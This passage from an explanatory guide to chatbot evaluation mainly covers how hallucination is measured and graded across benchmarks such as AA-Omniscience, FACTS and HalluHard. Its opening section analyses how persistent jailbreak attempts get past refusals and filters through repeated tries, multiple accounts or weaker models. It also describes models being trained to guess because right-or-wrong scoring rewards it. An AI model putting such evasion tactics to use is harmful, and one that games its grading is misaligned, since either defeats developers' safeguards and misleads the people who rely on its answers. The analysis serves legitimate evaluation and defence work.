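| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
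| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attacks, like repeated tries at an easy question, are rarely independent. If one of 100 prompts always works and the others never do, an attacker who tries all 100 is certain to succeed, while one who keeps repeating a bad prompt never will. Attackers can also raise their chances by learning from each refusal, so the 63% illustrates how quickly small risks add up and is not a forecast.

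This is one reason why a low attack success rate on a fixed set is weak evidence that a model will resist a persistent attacker. Another is that the set contains only known attacks, which the developer may have trained the model to resist, while an attacker can also try new ones.

Developers argue that their published rates often leave out the production filters, which make a successful attack much harder. If a filter independently caught 95% of the attacks that got past the model, a 1% success rate would fall to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would fall from 63% to about 5%. But the filter's failures may not be independent of the model's, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. Only a test of the whole system will show how often that happens.

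Developers can also limit the number of tries. OpenAI runs extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests, depending partly on the account's recent activity, and may tell users that their conversations have triggered multiple flags. It has also trained Astra to refuse more readily when an account seems risky, and made its filters better at connecting messages from different conversations. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who loses an account after ten tries has about a 10% chance of success. Using ten accounts raises the chance to about 63%, unless the company notices that they belong to the same person.

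Developers also close weaknesses over time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and runs new rounds of automated attacks. This makes each jailbreak less useful to an attacker, provided the company learns about it.

These are good reasons to think a real attacker will have a harder time than the table suggests, but they depend on the company's control over access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and try as often as they like. FAR.AI points out that people can also switch to a weaker model when one refuses, so strong safeguards at two companies do little to stop someone who can use a third.

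The shop has the opposite problem, because a false promise of a refund is useful only if it comes from the shop's own chatbot. Its visitors are often anonymous, so it has no accounts to suspend. Requiring a login and an order number before the chatbot discusses a refund would limit how often someone can try. Goh and colleagues argue more generally that a chatbot with a poor safety score may still be acceptable if measures like these make attacks unlikely.

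## Measuring hallucination with short factual questions

Chatbots also give false answers to clear questions that contain no mistake and come from someone who wants a correct answer. The simplest way to measure how often this happens is to ask thousands of short factual questions and count the wrong answers. Deciding what to divide that count by is harder. Depending on the choice, the leading model on one current benchmark has a hallucination rate of about 12% or about 57%.

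### Writing and grading the questions

A good test question has one short answer that a grader can check and that will not change. "How long do I have to return something?" is a bad question for the shop's chatbot because the answer depends on the item and the current policy. "Under the returns policy of 1 March 2026, how many days did customers have to return a sale item?" has one answer, 14, which will remain correct even if the shop later changes its policy.

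The grader marks each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy is the share of replies marked correct, so a chatbot that admits ignorance can score the same as one that makes things up.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from 2024, made this format popular. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that people often quote only SimpleQA's accuracy score, although its creators did not intend this. Robertson, Liang and colleagues object in *KGHaluBench* (2026) that a question with a single answer tests only one piece of knowledge.

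### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a harder benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that an automated agent wrote from authoritative sources, revising or discarding the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. The error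 rates are therefore much higher than they would be on a sample weighted by real use.

Models must answer from memory, without a search tool. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a table, the grade is "not attempted".

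The main result is the net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, after getting 36% of the questions right. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right but scored about −10 because it guessed far more often. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, a weakness that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Even the most cautious model, however, attempted 42% of the questions.

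Version 1.1 came out in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed saturated questions (those now too easy to distinguish between models) and the 600 questions it had published at launch. It also added new questions and fixed faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version because it is harder, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

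The company also published a new set of sample questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The models were tested at launch, before developers could have trained on the public questions, so the small difference mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If a model later does much better on the public set, contamination will be the most likely explanation.

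### Three hallucination rates from the same answers

Suppose two chatbots answer the same 1,000 questions, with no partial answers.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 700 | 500 |
| Wrong | 250 | 50 |
| Abstained | 50 | 450 |
| Net score | +45 | +45 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 25% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 26% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 83% | 10% |

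Publications call each of the last three rows a "hallucination rate". A company can use the share of all questions to estimate how often its users will get false answers if they ask questions like these. A user who has received an answer can use the share of attempts to estimate how likely it is to be false. The share of questions not answered correctly shows how often the chatbot states something false, rather than abstaining, when it fails to produce the right answer. In those cases, A nearly always states something false, while B nearly always abstains.

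AA-Omniscience uses the share of questions not answered correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrong. It reports that on SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate is therefore 26% by OpenAI's definition, 33% by AA-Omniscience's, and 54% if only the questions it attempted are counted.

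*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses another definition of the rate, which is how often a model answers when it should have abstained. One of its tests consists of 100 questions asked without the evidence needed to answer them. On this test, even a true answer from memory counts as a hallucination, and a program that always abstains scores 100% for accuracy.

AA-Omniscience's definition has a drawback too. If B learns the answers to 400 questions it used to abstain on, it will answer 900 correctly and 50 wrongly, and abstain on 50. Its hallucination rate will rise from 10% to 50%, although it gives no more false answers. Testers should therefore publish the number of correct, wrong and partial answers and of abstentions, so that anyone can calculate the rate they need.

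### The December 2026 leaderboard

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting led AA-Omniscience v1.1 in both accuracy, with 79%, and net score, with 67. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers:

79% − 67% = 12% of all questions

Fable answered more questions correctly than any other model, but it still did not answer 21% of them correctly. It gave false answers to 12% of the questions, so its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it answered falsely, is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

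Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Voss gives Carbon's rate as 4.2%, which means that when Carbon did not give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 4.2% of the time and otherwise abstained or gave a partial answer. Voss's summary that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" wrongly implies 42 false answers per 1,000 questions.

To find the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong, one needs its accuracy. Voss puts it among the models that answered at least 45% correctly, so it missed at most 55%:

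4.2% × 55% ≈ 2.3% of all questions

Carbon thus gave at most about 23 false answers per 1,000 questions, compared with about 120 for Fable. The misreading makes Carbon look worse than it was on this test, but it could also make a chatbot look better than it is, because someone who expects an error rate of 4.2% may not realise that the chatbot could decline to answer as many as half of such questions. Voss also lists the 4.2% alongside error rates of 3.3% to 7% for summaries, which come from a different task and have a different denominator.

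LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. It probably answers few questions correctly and abstains on nearly all the others, so a low hallucination rate means little without the accuracy rate. OpenAI argues that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. If asked a question in Māori, a model that has learned no Māori can simply say it doesn't know, while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence.

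A score that combines accuracy and the hallucination rate can also fall when a model answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis includes both in its overall score for models, the Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate (subtracted from 100%) a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable correctly answered ten more questions per 1,000, all of which it now abstains on. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the Index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points, so its Index score would fall. The net score avoids this because every additional correct answer raises it.

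### Why training on text produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of why models guess. Their 2026 paper is an updated version. The first part of the 2025 paper covers the early stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The researchers prove that this leads to false statements even if everything in the text is true.

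A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If a person's birthday is missing from the text, the model cannot work it out from other birthdays, but it has learned what sentences about birthdays look like and can complete one with a plausible date. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

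The proof treats the model as a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen false ones. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. Each time it labels a false statement true, the model also has a real chance of producing that falsehood itself. The researchers turn this into a lower limit:

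rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (number of valid replies / number of false replies) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text, and this stage of training tends to keep it small. A question about a birthday has 364 false replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.5%. If the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, the classifier will be wrong half the time, and the lower limit on the rate of false statements will be close to 100%.

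For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear only once in the training text gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With 100 million training examples, they would lower the 20% to about 18%, minus a further term, δ, for the model's miscalibration. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text mentions each of them many times.

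*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of the 2024 theory on which this work builds. In that theory, a "fact" is anything that could appear in the kind of documents used for training, whether or not it is true. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper defines errors as falsehoods, but its proof assumes that the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues plausibly expect real text, which contains many falsehoods, to produce even more errors, but they do not prove this.

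The estimate also doesn't explain some well-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers usually mention a scientific paper in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is imperfect learning, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Hallucinations are still not inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that used a list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. In later stages of training, developers can also teach a model to abstain. The second part of the argument is about why they have not done so more thoroughly.

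### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess.

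Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" lower than a reply containing false information. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a random guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

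The 2026 paper shows how much abstentions can distort a comparison of what models know. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini had abstained on 63% of the questions. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

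p − (1 − p) × L

This is greater than zero only when *p* is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester therefore sets:

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) The net score is the same rule with a threshold of 50% and a penalty of 1. Applied to chatbots A and B, the rule gives these total scores:

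| Confidence threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 700 | 500 |
| 50% | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| 75% | 3 | −50 | +350 |
| 90% | 9 | −1,550 | +50 |

A is better for someone who can easily check the answers, such as a quiz writer looking for ideas. B is better when mistakes have serious consequences. If a false promise about a refund costs the shop nine times what a correct answer saves it, the shop should use the 90% threshold.

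The threshold changes the ranking of real models too. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, but with a penalty of 9 it would score about −29 per 100 questions (79 − 9 × 12), while Carbon would score at least 24 (45 − 9 × 2.3). This comparison is rough because AA-Omniscience told the models to answer only when confident, without specifying a threshold. With a stated threshold of 90%, Fable might have abstained more.

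Penalties can also change which corrections look worth making. In the 2026 paper, the researchers tested a simple correction on four leading models of the time. They asked each model the same question twice and counted it as abstaining if the answers disagreed. This lowered all four models' accuracy on SimpleQA, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61 and Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36. With penalties based on a stated threshold of 50%, however, all four scores improved. Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and Grok's from 0.22 to 0.26.

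The correction also did better when the questions included an instruction to always guess. But for that case the researchers changed the correction to pick the better of the two answers, so the experiment does not show that one correction does best under every rule.

Simply stating the penalty for wrong answers raised some models' scores. With one point subtracted for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did.

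### Objections to the rule

A stated threshold is useful only if models act on it, and small models mostly do not. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have increased abstention, lowered the rate by less than one percentage point.

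Moon then told the models the probability that a given answer was correct, instead of having them estimate it. The models only had to compare that number with the threshold, but they still barely responded to it. They were mostly reacting to the words "I abstain", though a tester who saw only the 91% might have concluded that they were following the rule.

Larger models do better, but the four leading models in the 2026 paper were overconfident. Although they abstained more as the threshold rose, all four scored below zero at 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

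These results suggest that stating a penalty will not by itself make a chatbot cautious. The penalty is still worth keeping in the grading because it exposes the problem whether or not the model responds to it. Developers can also build the same penalty into training rewards. Moon's work suggests that testers can check a model's consistency by asking the same questions at several thresholds. A model that declines a question at 50% should not answer it at 90%, but one version Moon tested made inconsistent decisions of this kind on 40% of the questions.

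Another objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, since customers do not attach one to their questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without one are more realistic, but reply that an accuracy score also has a threshold, zero, which suits hardly anyone. The shop can avoid much of the problem by calculating scores at several thresholds, as in the table above, and seeing whether its preferred chatbot changes.

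The three grades are also crude. "Probably 14 days, but check your receipt" is more useful than an abstention and less dangerous than a confident error, but the grader has to put it in one of the three groups. AA-Omniscience's partial grade doesn't solve this, because it is for imprecise answers, not uncertain ones. Robertson and colleagues give one point for an abstention and up to three for an answer with three correct facts. This rewards admitting ignorance, but a model that abstained on everything would still get a third of the available points.

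The claim that scoreboards are a major reason why models still hallucinate has the least direct evidence. The experiment with the repeated questions shows which changes a scoreboard would reward, but not how developers make their decisions. Developments since 2025 fit the theory only partly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 26%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon reached 4% on a harder set of questions. Google evidently found a way to make a capable model abstain, even though many prominent benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining. It may have done so because AA-Omniscience and similar tests had begun to penalise guessing, or because customers complained about false answers.

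## Measuring hallucination in long answers, documents and conversations

People mostly ask chatbots for explanations, summaries and advice, and the replies often run to several paragraphs. The grades for short questions work badly on these long replies. If the shop's chatbot explains the returns process in 20 statements and one is false, marking the whole reply wrong gives it the same grade as a reply in which all 20 are false. Marking it correct hides an error that may cost the customer money.

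### Checking one claim at a time

Testers usually grade each claim in a long answer separately. The method comes from FActScore (2023), which asked models for biographies, split the text into single facts, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the method to many other topics with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in which a language model checks each fact by searching the web.

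Suppose a customer asks how to return something from the sale, and the chatbot replies: "You have 14 days to return sale items. They must be unopened. We pay the postage, and most refunds arrive within a week." The tester, or a language model doing the same job, works through the reply as follows:

1. Split it into claims that each state one thing. The last sentence contains two.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. A grader who sees only "They must be unopened" can't tell what "they" refers to.
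3. Look for evidence about each claim, in this case on the shop's help pages.
4. Label each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers have 14 days to return sale items | The returns page gives the same limit | Supported |
| The shop takes back sale items only if they are unopened | The returns page has the same rule | Supported |
| The shop pays the postage when customers return sale items | The returns page says that customers pay | Contradicted |
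| Most refunds for sale items arrive within a week | No page mentions how long refunds take | Unverifiable |

The help pages contradict one of the four claims (25%) and fail to support two (50%). Researchers could report either figure as the hallucination rate. FActScore's method gives 50%.

The claim about refunds may well be true. If the chatbot was supposed to answer only from the help pages, the claim still counts as a failure because it came from somewhere else. If the tester is checking factuality, someone should ask the refunds department before marking the claim false. Unverifiable claims should be reported separately, particularly for obscure subjects, where a search often finds no evidence for or against a claim.

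Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. A careless split turns "If the headphones are faulty, you can return them after 14 days" into "You can return the headphones after 14 days", which is false and not what the chatbot said. The method also misses omissions. If the chatbot tells a customer with sale headphones that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, but doesn't mention the exception for sale items, every claim may pass and the customer will still have the wrong deadline. To catch this, the tester can write a short list of facts each answer must contain.

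### What a 5% error rate means for a whole answer

If 5% of a chatbot's claims are false and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with 20 claims contains at least one false claim is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If each claim a chatbot makes has a 95% chance of being correct, independent of the others, about 23% of answers with 5 claims will contain at least one error, as will 92% of answers with 50 claims. A company whose chatbot typically makes 20 claims per answer could therefore truthfully advertise that 95% of its claims are correct when nearly two thirds of its answers contain an error.

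Errors tend to cluster within answers. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong and may get the next ten biographies right. In 100 answers with 20 claims each, a 5% error rate means 100 false claims. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 64 answers, but if they came in groups of five in the same answer, they would affect at most 20. Testers should count the affected answers directly, since that number can't be calculated from the claim error rate alone.

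The hallucination rate also depends on how results are averaged. Suppose one answer has 2 false claims out of 40 and another has 2 out of 4. Pooling the claims gives a rate of 9% (4 of 44), while averaging the two answers' rates of 5% and 50% gives 27.5%. The pooled rate is lower because pooling gives more weight to longer answers.

A chatbot can also lower its rate by saying less. SAFE's creators dealt with this by combining precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with a measure of whether the answer contains enough facts. They chose a number *K* of supported facts that a user would want:

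precision = supported claims / (supported + unsupported claims)

recall = supported claims / K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a cautious chatbot makes 10 claims, all supported, and a talkative one makes 20, of which 19 are supported. With *K* set at 20, the cautious chatbot scores 67% and the talkative one 95%. With *K* at 10, the cautious one scores 100% and the talkative one 97%. A small *K* suits a shop whose customers want one deadline and one address.

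The subject of the questions can affect hallucination rates more than any of these factors. In 2025 OpenAI tested seven of its models, without browsing, on FActScore and on LongFact, a set of prompts published with SAFE. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore's biographies. Most concepts appear in many textbooks and encyclopedias, while some of the people in FActScore are obscure.

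### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Checking claims is easier when all the evidence is in one document. The best-known test of this kind is a leaderboard run by the software company Vectara, which asks models to summarise documents and measures how often the summaries contain claims the documents don't support. As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top and no longer separated them well, so Vectara replaced the leaderboard with a version based on a richer dataset.

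Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests more than summarization. According to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, it has 1,719 examples, each requiring a detailed response based entirely on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The benchmark also checks that the response addresses the user's request, because otherwise a model could pass by writing one accurate but unhelpful sentence.

Results on the two kinds of test look very different. Voss lists error rates of 3.3% to 7% for summaries, while Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the examples in the second version of FACTS Grounding, where a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a response. If each response had 20 claims and errors were independent, a 31% failure rate would require only 1.8% of claims to be unsupported.

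Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark can also mislead. LLM Stats lists a score of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the finished model scored 74.2% on the benchmark's second version, which uses different judge models. Putting the two numbers in one table would make it look as if the model had become much worse.

Chatbots answer less faithfully from longer documents. In a test of 35 open-weight models on questions whose answers were in the supplied text, the best model made up 1.19% of its answers and the median model about 25% when the text was 32,000 tokens long. The rates rose steeply when the researchers extended the text to as much as 200,000 tokens. A shop's chatbot that summarises a one-page policy faithfully may not do the same with a 300-page supplier contract.

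A chatbot's accuracy when it answers from a document is weak evidence of its accuracy without one. With a document, the model mostly has to restate facts it has been given, but to answer an open question it has to recall them from training, where they may have appeared once or never.

### The four parts of FACTS

Google combined both kinds of task in a larger suite, also called FACTS, which it released on 9 December 2025. It has four parts:

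- Grounding, the test with long documents.
- Parametric, which asks short factual questions that the model must answer from memory.
- Search, which asks questions that need a search tool. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so the results don't depend on who has the better one.
- Multimodal, which asks questions about images.

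The overall score is the average accuracy on the four parts. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 examples and left a private set with Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns. Kaggle runs the models on both sets. These are the highest scores at launch, from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025):

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
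| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 25.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% | 53.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than its predecessor on factual knowledge but 5 points lower on faithfulness to documents, a drop that the margins of error, about 2 points on each score, would not easily explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had nearly the same overall score, although GPT-5 scored 14 points higher with a search tool and 7 points lower from memory. A company choosing between these two should have ignored the average and compared their scores on the part of the test closest to its own product.

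Subtracting 68.8% from 100% does not give a hallucination rate, because a model also loses accuracy when it abstains.

By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 67.71%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). This is slightly below the December record, even though the model scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on Search (85.56%) and Parametric (78.93%). Either it lost almost nine points on the other two parts combined, or Kaggle changed the scoring. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released much stronger models since, so 67.71% is a poor guide to what chatbots can do now.

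### Two checks for every citation

A citation needs an existence check and a support check. For the existence check, the tester searches for the source and compares the title, authors, date and other details with the real record. For the support check, the tester opens the source and checks whether it supports the claim. Suppose the shop's chatbot promises free return postage and cites section 4 of the returns policy. Section 4 exists but is about gift cards, so the citation passes the existence check and fails the support check.

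A working link shows only that the cited source exists. Testers are tempted to stop there because a program can check links in seconds, while checking whether the source supports the claim may require reading a 40-page judgment. Testers also need a rule for claims that the source only partly supports. If the source says that a drug helped patients over 60 and the chatbot writes that it helped patients, most graders should fail the claim, since a younger patient may rely on it.

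The tester should also count the factual claims that have no citation. Otherwise a chatbot can get a perfect citation score by citing one source correctly and leaving its other claims uncited.

### HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, combines claim checking with both citation checks and multi-turn conversations. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers an opening question, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up, such as one a law student might ask. Each conversation has two follow-ups, so it produces three answers to grade.

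In subjects other than programming, the instructions require the model to put a citation next to each factual statement. A program extracts the cited claims and samples five from each answer, so that long and short answers count equally. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then searches for each source and reads the full text where it can, including PDF files. Each of the three subjects has 100 opening questions, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and subject.

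A claim counts as a hallucination even if the source supports it in part, or even if the chatbot cites a real case but gets the year or page number wrong. Abstentions don't count, and neither do claims whose source the judge couldn't open.

Checking claims in isolation failed for computer code, because a function may look invented when the same answer defines it a few lines earlier. The judge therefore read each of the 600 programming answers whole and marked as hallucinated any answer in which it found an invented package, a false installation step or a wrong function call.

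The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models without web search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
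| GLM-4.7-thinking | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The average column combines a share of claims for three subjects with a share of answers for programming, so it is fine for ranking models but doesn't describe anything a user would experience. The rates are also high by design, because the researchers wanted difficult questions and required precise citations from models that could not look anything up. With web search, the lowest rate was 30.2%, for Opus 4.5.

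Updates in the summer of 2026 reported hallucination rates without search of 46.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 74.8% for GLM-5.2. The rate for OpenAI's model is 7 points lower than for the version in the table, and GLM's is about 2 points lower.

For two of the models, the researchers reported the two citation checks separately on the research questions. A claim whose source fails the existence check automatically fails the support check too, so subtracting one rate from the other gives the approximate share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

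| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, claim unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% |

Search hardly changed the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that misused a real source. A tester who ran only the existence check would miss this and conclude that search had nearly solved the problem for both models. The researchers point out that the models often could not open PDF files, the format of most papers online, so a model could find a paper and still have to guess at its contents. Opus cited encyclopedia-like pages more often, which probably helped it.

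More reasoning didn't always help either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Its answers also became more detailed, citing 920 different sources at the high setting compared with 647 with reasoning off. Because longer answers contain more claims, a lower rate may not mean fewer false ones, and sampling five claims per answer isn't enough to tell.

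In a side experiment with 350 short questions, models abstained much more often than they did in the long answers. A model that often abstains on a test like AA-Omniscience may therefore still fill a long answer with guesses. On questions about artworks and research papers, the models abstained more often on invented works than on real but little-known ones. The researchers think this is because the training text contains a little information about obscure works, enough to prompt a guess. If they are right, a tester who uses only invented names, as in PhantomBench, will underestimate how often a chatbot makes things up about obscure real subjects.

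### How early errors carry forward

A model reads the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, before it writes each reply. Suppose the shop's chatbot wrongly tells the headphone customer that sale items have a 30-day limit, and the customer asks for the last possible date. The chatbot correctly adds 30 days to the purchase date, but the answer is still false. The tester should record this second error as inherited, because correcting the first answer would remove both errors.

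In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose over the three turns of each conversation for legal, research and medical questions. They fell for programming, where conversations usually started with a request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave models fewer opportunities to hallucinate.

The researchers attribute the rise to models building on their earlier mistakes, and they found some direct evidence for this. Between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2) of the false references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. Because most did not reappear, repetition can explain only part of the rise. A false statement may also lead to new ones without being repeated. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since people tend to ask for more detail as a conversation goes on.

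One way to separate these explanations is to ask the later questions without the conversation history. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about images. It measured the share of objects mentioned in a reply that were not in the picture. Without the history, this rate stayed nearly flat, at 21% to 25% after the opening turns, which suggests that the later questions themselves were not much harder. The same study found that improvements on single-question tests mostly did not carry over to conversations.

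Suppose a chatbot gets its first answer wrong in 20 of 100 conversations, then gets the follow-up wrong in 14 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. Mistakes carrying forward could explain why the error rates are 70% and 10%, but so could difficult subjects that cause errors in both answers. To separate these explanations, the tester can correct the first answer, keep the rest of the conversation, and ask the follow-up again. Removing the history instead would make a follow-up such as "And what about the other one?" meaningless.

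So the tester replaces the 20 false first answers with correct ones and asks the follow-ups again. If the chatbot still gets 5 of them wrong, the early mistakes account for up to 9 of the 22 follow-up errors. The true number may be smaller, since the corrected answers also give the chatbot facts it may not have known. Each version needs several runs, as in the tests with typos.

Errors can also decrease as text passes from one step to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of AI agents in which each agent refined the previous one's response. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell by about 36%, from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. This is probably because refining a text involves looking for errors in it, whereas a chatbot answering a follow-up question usually builds on its earlier answer. Testers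 should still count the supported claims at each stage, in case the later agents removed errors by deleting most of the details.

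## Checking the grader and calculating the margin of error

If a grader wrongly marks 5% of true answers as false, a chatbot that never makes a mistake will appear to have a hallucination rate of 5%. Even with a perfect grader, another equally good set of questions would produce a slightly different rate. To estimate the size of both errors, testers need a sample of answers that people have graded carefully and a record of which questions are related.

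### Exact matching, people and judge models

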